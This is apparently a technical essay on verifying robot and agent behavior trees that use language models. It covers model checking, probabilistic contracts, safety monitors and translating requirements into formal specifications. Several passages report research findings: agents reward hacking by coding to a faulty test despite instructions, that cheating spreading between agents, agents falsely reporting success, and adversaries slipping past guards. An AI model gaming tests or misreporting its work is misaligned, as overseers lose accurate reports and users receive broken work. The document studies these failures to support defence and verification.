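A gripper that picks up similar boxes all day has a fairly well-defined success rate, but a language model's chance of success depends on its prompt, and small differences can matter a great deal. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy the test, and Vaid counted how many agents did so anyway. When the instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, single agents using one of the models cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents in teams who did not get that sentence and had an empty record of their teammates' work. A failure rate measured with one set of instructions would have been wrong for the other by a factor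 of more than seven.

Such a rate may not stay the same either. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that engineers must re-estimate their probabilities whenever somebody updates or replaces the language model. They add that each step of an agent's run depends on the conversation so far, so a hundred steps from a few long runs are not a hundred independent trials. If another company hosts the model, the model might change without any change to the tree.

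An adversary is a bigger problem for the calculation, because an average over ordinary inputs is of little use when the adversary chooses the inputs. Bensalem and colleagues cite tests in which language models without a dedicated monitor missed 12.24 percent of direct requests that were outside their remit, and 70.72 percent when the testers disguised the requests. If three independent checks each missed 12.24 percent, a bad request would get past all of them about once in 550 attempts. At 70.72 percent, it would get past them more than one time in three, even if the checks remained independent. An attacker can also keep trying. If a guard fails on 1 percent of an attacker's attempts, a rate that 300 trials without a failure cannot rule out, it has a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in 300 attempts.

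### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Two leaves that call the same language model share its weaknesses, so some of their failures will coincide. Vaid's experiments show another source of dependence, since one agent's misconduct can change what the next agent does. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents and six commercial models. In the team experiments, agents could open a file containing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected.

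Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Among agents in teams, 94 percent of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. This matters to an engineer who has two agents solve the same problem and counts on at least one of them being honest. If each cheats independently 7 percent of the time, both cheat in about 0.5 percent of cases. If the second sees the first one's accepted code, both cheat in about 6.6 percent of cases, or 13 times as often. These rates come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough. But in a more controlled experiment, which varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, a single one also raised cheating, from 9 to 86 percent in one model and from 17 to 58 percent in another.

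In a fallback, the second child runs just after the first has failed. If the first child's rejected work is still on the blackboard, the second child may read it. Vaid tested a similar situation with an AI reviewer that rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. A programmer who wants the alternatives to fail independently should therefore clear the failed attempt from the blackboard before the second child runs, although the second child then cannot learn from the first one's mistakes.

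A fresh context also seems to reduce cheating. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent.

In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On the second problem in these networks, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the experiments used one kind of task, a programming problem with a faulty test. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. These results show that the dependence between two leaves can be large, but not how large it will be in another tree, so an engineer has to measure it with the leaves running together. The engineer also has to check what the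 log records as success, because a log that relied on the faulty test would have recorded all of this cheating as success.

### Temporal logic with probabilities

The formulas for sequences and fallbacks give the probability that a run succeeds. An engineer may also want the probability of something happening along the way, such as a household robot leaving the stove unattended for too long. Probabilistic model checkers calculate this from a Markov chain of the whole system. They use PCTL, a version of the branching logic CTL in which a bound on probability replaces "on all paths":

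$$P_{\ge 0.99}\,[\,G\,\neg\textit{unsafe}\,]$$

This means that with probability at least 0.99, the system never reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose a robot is cooking. At each step it either finishes and turns off the stove, with probability 0.8, or leaves the kitchen, with probability 0.2. Once outside, it comes back with probability 0.9 and stays away too long with probability 0.1. If $x_K$ and $x_A$ are the chances that it eventually stays away too long, starting in the kitchen and starting outside it, then

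$$x_K = 0.2\,x_A, \qquad x_A = 0.1 + 0.9\,x_K .$$

The solution is about 2.4 percent for a robot in the kitchen and 12.2 percent for one that has left. The property above is false in both states, but it would be true in the kitchen with 0.95 in place of 0.99. Programs such as PRISM and Storm solve equations like these for much larger chains.

Robotics researchers already use this approach for components that learn. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) describes a farm robot with machine-learned perception. Its developers modeled the robot as a Markov chain and used PRISM to check PCTL properties. If a model is too large to solve, an engineer can simulate it many times and count how often a property holds, a method called statistical model checking. *AS2FM* (2025) does this for complete models of robot software, including their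 behavior trees. By a standard inequality, about 18,400 simulated runs are enough to estimate a probability within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence, regardless of the model's size. The estimate will still be wrong about the real robot if the model's probabilities are wrong.

Nobody has to assign probabilities to the language model, though. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) defines a Markov decision process as a Markov chain with a set of possible actions in each state, where each action has its own probabilities. An engineer can leave the choice of action to the language-model leaf, as in an ordinary nondeterministic model, and use probabilities only for things that are easier to measure, such as how often a gripper slips. The checker then calculates the lowest probability of staying safe over all possible ways of choosing. For example,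 if no available action ever has more than a 0.1 percent chance of breaking something, and the tree allows ten actions, the robot breaks nothing with probability at least

$$0.999^{10} \approx 0.990,$$

whatever the language model chooses. Like other proofs that allow any choice, this one needs no success rate for the leaf but cannot show that the robot will get anything done.

### A Markov chain learned from thirty runs

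ProbGuard, the monitor that cut household agents' unsafe actions by 65 percent, relies on a Markov chain of the agent's own behavior. Wang and Wei begin with a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often the agent went from one state to another in recorded runs and estimates

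$$\hat{P}(s \to s') = \frac{n_{ss'} + 1}{n_s + k_s},$$

where $n_{ss'}$ is the number of moves from $s$ to $s'$, $n_s$ is the number of all moves from $s$, and $k_s$ is the number of different moves that the designer considers possible. Adding one to each count keeps a possible move from getting probability zero just because it did not occur in the records. While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If this is below a threshold, ProbGuard either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

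The household agent used GPT-4o-mini, an older model, in a simulator:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

At the strictest setting, the agent completed only about one task in ten. Warning the agent led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than halting it at 0.5.

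Wang and Wei also tried ProbGuard on a driving simulator whose software contains no language model. It warned before every violation in seven scenarios, in one case 38.66 seconds ahead. That warning came at a threshold of 0.7, at which ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe run, so it doesn't show that ProbGuard can tell unsafe runs from safe ones. At 0.3 there were no false alarms, and the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. A hundredth of a second is too short to be useful, since each check takes about a tenth of a second.

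The probabilities are rough. Wang and Wei learned each chain from 30 runs. By their own analysis, a household chain would need between 530 and 100,000 runs to guarantee, at 95 percent confidence, that the estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. A 10-point margin is still far too wide to support a claim like "safe with probability 0.99". The formula also adds one to each transition count, and with so few runs these additions can outweigh the observed data. If the agent visited a state four times, had three possible moves there, and never made the unsafe one, the formula gives the unsafe move a probability of 1/7, or 14 percent. That is a reasonable precaution for a monitor, but the 14 percent comes more from the formula than from the agent's observed behavior.

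Even with more runs, the chain would still assume that the next move depends only on the current state, whereas a language model also reads the conversation that led there. An agent that has just received a second urgent errand may be more likely to leave the kitchen than one that has not, but the chain treats both as being in the same state. Wang and Wei list this as the main threat to their results and say that their statistical guarantee does not cover it. Warnings add another difficulty, because ProbGuard learned the chain from agents that had not received any. ProbGuard is best understood as an early-warning system whose threshold the user has to tune by experiment, and the results in the table are reasonable evidence that it works as one.

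### Contracts that hold most of the time

In engineering, a contract is an assumption paired with a guarantee that depends on it. Engineers can chain contracts so that one component's guarantee serves as the next component's assumption. Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts for language-model agents in which each guarantee holds only with some probability.

Their example is a care robot that has to visit three residents and bring water if needed. The first layer checks the language model's plan against the caregiver's instructions and the rules of the home. The second checks whether the robot may act in its current surroundings, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements, for instance by limiting the force of its arm. The run is safe if all three guarantees hold.

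The paper assigns them probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. These are illustrations based loosely on published results, since the authors ran no experiments. Without any knowledge of how the failures are related, the probability of a safe run is at least

$$0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 - 2 = 0.77 .$$

If the layers failed independently, it would be the product, 0.787. The third calculation uses conditional probabilities. If the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the second might succeed on 94 percent of the plans it receives and the third on 96 percent, which gives

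$$0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 \approx 0.857 .$$

This formula is exact however the layers depend on each other, because each factor is the probability that a layer works given that the previous ones did. It is also the hardest to use, because the engineer has to measure every layer on the inputs that reach it.

One of the paper's other formulas is wrong. It adds the probabilities that two layers fail together to 0.77, giving a supposed lower bound of 0.830. This is higher than the exact value for the same inputs, 0.826, because the formula doesn't subtract the case in which all three layers fail. The inputs are also inconsistent, since two exact formulas give 0.826 and 0.857 for the same robot. Neither mistake affects the simple bound of 0.77.

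Bensalem and colleagues warn that layers using the same language model may fail together, and they conclude that a calculation assuming independence would then be too pessimistic. This is correct for their design, in which every layer has to work, because failures that coincide spoil fewer runs in total. But for a fallback, or for several guards of which only one has to catch the error, assuming independence makes the system look safer than it is.

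The proposal is more useful as a way to organize measurements than as a source of guarantees. It shows which probabilities an engineer would need and that one weak layer limits the whole system. If the second layer dropped to 0.75, the simple bound would fall to 0.62, and raising the other two layers to 0.99 would bring it only to 0.73. The paper describes its bounds as a target for certification, because no existing method can reliably estimate the probabilities from a language-model agent's runs.

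### Adding up the likely answers

For a single prompt, a program can do better than sampling if it can read the language model's next-token probabilities, because it can then calculate how likely an answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to put limits on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt meets some requirement.

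BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses, in which every branch adds a token. The probability of a partial response is the product of the probabilities along its branches. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable response that it has not dealt with yet. If the response is unfinished, BEAVER runs the language model once to get all possible next tokens. If it is complete, a separate program checks whether it meets the requirement. At any time,

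$$\text{probability of accepted responses} \;\le\; P \;\le\; 1 - \text{probability of rejected responses},$$

where $P$ is the true probability that the response meets the requirement.

Suppose a leaf should answer with one of four directions. BEAVER might find that "north" has probability 0.60, "south" 0.25 and the forbidden "hover" 0.05, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. The probability of a permitted answer is then between 0.85 and 0.95. If BEAVER next finds another forbidden answer with probability 0.06, the upper limit drops to 0.89. Unlike a confidence interval, these limits are certain, and they account for rare answers that sampling would probably miss. Wadhwa and colleagues also proved that always taking the most probable response first covers every response above a chosen probability in the fewest runs of the language model.

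The BEAVER paper tested five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The models were required not to reveal email addresses from a leaked collection, not to write insecure code and not to produce toxic text. The paper called a prompt risky if the model met the requirement with a probability below 90 percent, and safe otherwise. For toxic text, BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that draws samples and adds up their probabilities, and it ran the model fewer times. For insecure code, it proved only about 1.2 times as many. Each prompt took around two minutes.

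BEAVER often could not reach a verdict. In the code task, it left 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model. A "safe" verdict still allows up to 10 percent of responses to be bad. If each of 20 independent steps met the requirement 90 percent of the time, all 20 would meet it in only about 12 percent of runs.

The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models. The limits apply only to one prompt and one way of sampling, in which each token is drawn with exactly the probability the model gives it. Responses could be at most 16 or 32 tokens long, because the number of possible responses grows very quickly with length. Models that reason at length before answering would exceed that length, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and applied BEAVER only to the answer. In the code task, the reasoning often contained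 a secure draft, but the answer that followed was still risky in 22 percent of these cases for one model and 49 percent for another.

To cover more than one prompt, they randomly sampled prompts from a large adversarial set and applied ordinary statistics to BEAVER's verdicts. At 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the prompts designed to extract email addresses were risky for every model. The result applies only to that set of prompts, and an attacker can write others.

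This kind of calculation works best for a leaf with short answers and few possible prompts, such as a drone leaf whose prompt contains only the four coordinates on the 10-by-10 grid. An engineer could read off the probability of each direction for every prompt, apply the program's sampling settings, and use the results as the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. The chain would be exact as long as the weights, wording and settings stayed the same and the program made a fresh draw at every tick. A probabilistic model checker could then calculate the chance that the drone reaches its goal within 50 ticks, without anyone estimating a success rate.

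## When a model supplies the specification, the tree or the success report

A proof about a behavior tree depends on the tree and the property being correct, and a calculated success rate depends on the log of successes being accurate. Programmers used to write the tree and the property, and ordinary code decided whether a leaf had succeeded. A language model can now do all three. If it makes a mistake, the proof may still be valid but prove something other than what the user asked about.

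### From plain language to a planning problem

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in their field. Their main evidence is a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations from plain language into a planning language described the same task as the original text.

The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The planning language is PDDL, in which one file lists the actions possible in a domain and another gives the objects, starting state and goal of a particular problem. A program called a planner then searches for a series of actions that reaches the goal. The language models received the first file and an English description of the problem, and had to write the second file. The benchmark contains 145,918 template-based descriptions of problems about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.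 Some descriptions list every fact, while others summarize, for example by asking for every tower of blocks to be turned upside down.

Many different files can describe the same problem, so Zuo and colleagues wrote an algorithm that fills in everything a goal implies, turns the model's file and the correct one into graphs, and tests whether the graphs match, ignoring the objects' names. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1 percent had valid syntax and 94.4 percent were solvable, but only 24.8 percent were correct. A planner would have found a plan for most of the incorrect files without reporting an error.

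The 34.2 percent is the score of another model, Gemma 2 27B, after training on the benchmark's own examples, so the range comes from two models from 2024. Many of their errors were rather technical. The models kept declaring object types, as PDDL files often do, although these domains have none, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations.

Newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested three models on samples of about 60 Planetarium problems, with up to two rounds of automatic repair. The table shows how many of the final files were semantically correct:

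| Model | No example in the prompt | One example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The old range still roughly fits a small, cheap model but is badly out of date for a strong one. Even so, 60 correct files out of 60 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 5 percent, and these domains are simple. On problems with durations and quantities, the automatic checks accepted at least 93 percent of the files from the two stronger models, but only 7 to 25 percent of the files matched the reference. That comparison counts a different but equally good file as a mismatch, so the true error rate on these problems is unknown.

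Some natural-language goals cannot be expressed in a given planning domain, and a model should then refuse to translate them. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) asked employees of their company, most of whom had never used PDDL, for goals for testing video games. Half of the 90 goals they collected could not be expressed in the given domain. Six models from 2025 gave the right answer in 92 to 96 percent of cases. Together they wrote a formula for an inexpressible goal 18 times and refused an expressible one 9 times. The first mistake is worse because a formula for some other goal goes straight to the planner, while a refusal prompts the user to rephrase the goal.

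### One sentence, two formulas

A PDDL goal describes a state to reach, but safety rules are often about order and time, so an engineer needs them in temporal logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had each of six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times. The best model, GPT-5.2, got 83 percent right.

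One requirement defeated most of the models. It allows manual override of an automatic mode except during EMCON and HERO, two military conditions that restrict radio transmission. GPT-5-mini translated it as

$$G\,((\textit{auto} \land \neg\textit{emcon} \land \neg\textit{hero}) \Rightarrow X\,\textit{override}),$$

where *override* means that the system permits manual override and $X$ means "at the next step". The formula is well formed and looks sensible. But the exception in the sentence is a prohibition, which needs a different formula:

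$$G\,((\textit{emcon} \lor \textit{hero}) \Rightarrow \neg\textit{override}).$$

An implication is true whenever its first part is false. During EMCON, the first part of GPT-5-mini's formula is false, so the formula places no restriction on the system. Two runs, with the automatic mode on throughout, show the difference:

| Run | GPT-5-mini's formula | The prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| EMCON is always in force, and the system always permits override | true | false |
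| Neither condition is ever in force, and the system never permits override | false | true |

Both runs break the requirement, so a full translation has to combine the two formulas. With GPT-5-mini's formula alone, a model checker would pass a system that permits override throughout EMCON.

Only 17 percent of the translations of this requirement were right, and four of the six models never got it right in five attempts. Asking such a model again and taking the most common answer would only confirm the mistake. Newcomb and Ochoa rejected roughly 115 of the 450 formulas, a few of them for style. They found 23 that could be true of a system that violates its requirement, and 32 that left out part of the requirement. According to *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), translation succeeds less often as formulas get longer and their temporal operators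 become more deeply nested.

Automatic checks of the formula alone do not catch such errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator whose output was well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial in 86.2 percent of cases but had the intended meaning in only 27.8 percent. A better check is to write a few short traces by hand, mark each as allowed or forbidden, and have a program evaluate the formula on them. The first run in the table would have exposed GPT-5-mini's mistake. Someone who knows the requirement can write such a trace without knowing how to read temporal logic. This check does not help with a rule that nobody has thought of, like the one Ingrand's survey drone broke.

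### Facts that need a judge

A condition such as "battery below 20 percent" depends on a sensor reading. The sensor may be inaccurate, but an engineer can measure the error and raise the threshold to allow for it. No sensor can measure whether a message is harmful or whether a programmer fixed the tests properly, so a person or a model has to judge, and the tree uses that judgment.

Suppose an agent may send a message only after a judge has passed it. A model checker can prove the first of these statements, but the user wants the last:

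$$G\,(\textit{send} \Rightarrow \textit{passed}), \qquad G\,(\textit{passed} \Rightarrow \textit{harmless}), \qquad G\,(\textit{send} \Rightarrow \textit{harmless}).$$

The last statement follows from the first only if the middle one is also true, that is, if the judge never passes a harmful message. No search of the tree can establish that. If the agent drafts 1,000 harmful messages and the judge misses 5 percent of them, the agent will send about 50, even though the proof of the first statement is correct. As with model-answered guards, the error rate may be much higher when an attacker writes the messages.

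Using one model to judge another's work has the same weakness. Rosa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini decide whether each generated planning file was faithful to its description. They checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13, about as many as expected by chance. Of the 12 files it accepted, 3 were wrong.

Robots increasingly rely on models to check what they see. *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) describes trees in which a vision-language model, a model that answers questions about images, determines whether conditions hold. A condition checks the result of each action. The robot makes up to three attempts, and if all of them fail, the tree notifies a member of staff. This design is sensible, but each retry is another chance for the model to mistake a failure for a success. If an object is missing, so that the action cannot succeed, and each check has an independent 10 percent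 chance of this error, the robot will carry on as if it had the object in about 27 percent of such cases.

The meaning of a visual condition can also change during training. Large vision-language models are slow and expensive, so Moon and Cohen (2026), in *Lightweight and Faithful Visual Condition Checking in Behavior Trees*, train small models to replace them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing the task, needs less supervision than copying a large model's answers, but they warn that it can change what a condition means. For example, a model that checks the condition "hole ahead" might learn to report success whenever turning helps the robot complete its task, even if there is no hole. The robot might still do well, but a proof that it never steps forward when "hole ahead" succeeds would no longer guarantee that it never steps forward when there is a hole.

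Moon and Cohen therefore also reward the small model for agreeing with an expert model. Across seven tasks, their method did better than imitation learning or reinforcement learning alone, and the small model agreed strongly with the expert. The small model can still copy the expert's mistakes, so an engineer has to compare its answers with the real scene to measure the condition's error rate.

Keeping the condition in its own node at least makes that comparison possible. In *If, Then, Otherwise*, Lee, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) gave navigation agents instructions of the form "if you see this, go there, otherwise go elsewhere". The agents often followed a plausible route on the wrong branch, which the usual measures of success and path length did not reveal. Separating the judgment about the condition from the navigation doubled performance.

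Narrowing the question also helps. In *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation* (2025), a robot screws caps on vials, and conditions check after each phase whether it succeeded. Separate trained models process the camera image, the forces on the arm and the touch-sensor signals, and the condition combines their outputs. The result is still an estimate, but people can easily tell whether a cap is on, so engineers can check the models' outputs against what actually happened.

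An engineer can narrow "the tests were fixed properly" in a similar way. Ordinary code can check that all the tests pass, that nobody has deleted or disabled any, and that the test files are unchanged except where a person has approved a change. The engineer can then prove properties about those facts and leave the rest, such as whether the new code is good, to a reviewer.

### When a leaf wrongly reports success

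A wrong return status does its damage at once, because the nodes above the leaf decide what to do next on the basis of that status. Suppose an agent has to repair a faulty program and publish it:

```
Release (sequence)
├── Repair (fallback)
│   ├── Fix (language model: correct the program and report the result)
│   └── Escalate (action: wait until a programmer approves a repair)
└── Publish (action: publish the program)
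```

All the control nodes have memory, so finished steps do not run again. If Fix reports success without having fixed anything, Repair also succeeds and never calls the programmer. Release then moves on to Publish. The designer included Escalate for this situation, but it runs only if Fix reports failure.

The remedy is to put Fix in a sequence with an action that runs the tests and succeeds only if they all pass:

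| What Fix did before reporting success | Fix's report decides | The test run decides |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the program | publishes | publishes |
| Changed nothing | publishes the faulty program | calls the programmer |
| Rewrote the tests so that they pass | publishes the faulty program | calls the programmer, if the tests come from a protected copy |
| Introduced a fault that no test covers | publishes the faulty program | publishes the faulty program |

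Model checking shows the same difference. If the formal model lets Fix return success at any time, a checker will find that the original tree can publish a program that has neither passed the tests nor received a programmer's approval. If the tree includes the test run, the checker can prove that this never happens, as long as nothing changes the program between the test and publication. It can also prove that the original tree runs Publish only after Fix has reported success or a programmer has approved a repair, but this doesn't establish that the program works.

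False reports of success are common. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested models on household-style tasks with a simulated robot and compared each model's report with the simulator's state. Every model that failed any trial falsely reported success at least once, and DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial. The model Wake and Wagle tested on block stacking also often reported completion too early.

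*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured false success reports on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps where a program can check the database afterwards. Agents that explicitly signal completion claimed success in 75.8 percent of their failures. At that rate, if an agent completed 80 percent of its tasks and reported all of those correctly, about 16 percent of its success reports would be false.

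Language models that judged the runs afterwards did little better than chance on AppWorld. Given one real success and one falsely reported success, the best judge would rank the real one higher about 54 percent of the time. The agents often read data, changed nothing and then claimed to have finished. The judges took long, complicated activity as a sign of success. A simpler detector that used the sequence of app calls would rank such a pair correctly 95 percent of the time.

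A separate judge can work if success is visible in the result. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) includes a task whose result had to contain a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The agent judged its own work wrongly at a rate of 0.50, even though all the requirements were visible. A separate model acting as judge made no such errors on this task, but its error rate was 0.44 on another task where the measure of success was hidden. Each setup had only three repetitions, so these figures are rough. For the first task, a designer could check all five requirements with an ordinary program and would then need neither the agent's verdict nor the judge's.

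*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic scores its models on false completion claims and has acknowledged that Opus 5 may pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them. By design, every sequence and fallback in a behavior tree also passes on its children's reports without verifying them, so the check has to be next to the leaf.

### Trees that a model writes

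A language model can also write the whole tree, but it may include actions the robot cannot perform. Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026), in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, prevent this with what they call a contract, which the robot supplies. It lists the robot's skills and their parameters, the control nodes that the tree may contain and, optionally, templates for common patterns. A coding agent reads the contract and writes a tree. Before the robot runs it, a program on the robot checks that the syntax is right, every leaf is a listed skill with suitable parameters, and every control node is permitted. If the tree fails the check, the agent gets the error message and can try again up to five times.

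Salfity and colleagues tested two models on 60 tasks in simulation:

| Model | Templates | Valid at the first attempt | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | no | 98% | 93% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 100% | 97% |
| Gemma 4 31B | no | 85% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 31B | yes | 90% | 83% |

A valid tree can still fail at its task. Without templates, Gemma eventually produced a valid tree for 55 of the 60 tasks, but 25 of those trees failed. Most of them failed because of errors like trying to pick something up with a full gripper. Gemma never produced a working tree for searching two places for an object and putting it on a table, which requires a fallback in the right position.

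The check also accepts a sequence with memory on or off, because the contract lists memory as an option the model may set. It would therefore not catch a tree that skips conditions it should keep testing.

Models also don't always refuse requests that the robot cannot fulfill. Salfity and colleagues gave each model ten such requests on each of two robots, one simulated and one real, and the models refused only five to seven out of ten. In most of the other cases, they wrote a valid tree for something similar. For instance, an agent asked to call the elevator might have the robot drive there and wait. The tree uses only permitted skills, so it passes the check.

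*BTGenBot-2* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) presents a small, one-billion-parameter model that writes trees for the BehaviorTree.CPP library. Before execution, a program checks each tree's syntax and whether its nodes and actions are on a closed list. If either check fails, the model has to generate the tree again. During execution, a second program detects leaves that return failure, and the model writes a new subtree if the tree cannot recover by itself.

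On 52 simulated tasks, without an example in the prompt, the two checks raised the share of trees with valid syntax from 96 to 100 percent and the share of completed tasks from 85 to 90 percent. Three experts judged that 94 percent of the trees matched their tasks, with or without the checks. The second check also depends on leaves reporting their results accurately, since a false report of success never triggers a repair.

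A model checker can verify a generated tree like any other, because the proof depends on the nodes and their order, whoever wrote them. The check may be fast enough to run before every execution. The trees in BTGenBot-2's training data have 11 nodes on average, and Serbinowska and colleagues checked a far larger tree, though one with few variables, in seconds. The checker should run again whenever the language model replaces a subtree, since the old proof does not cover the new tree.

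This requires an engineer to describe formally what each skill does to the world, which neither the contract nor the list of actions includes. The description is worth writing because it can be reused for every tree the model writes for that robot. General rules, such as never grasping with a full gripper, can also be reused, and could catch some of Gemma's failures before the robot moves.

It is harder to verify that the tree does what the user asked, because the property to check has to come from the request. If the same model writes both the tree and the property, it may misread the request the same way twice. Given "call the elevator", it could write a tree that drives the robot to the elevator and a formula that requires the robot to get there eventually. The checker would confirm that the tree satisfies the formula, even though the robot never calls the elevator. A person therefore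 has to write the property or at least test it on a few example traces, including one in which the robot reaches the elevator but never calls it.
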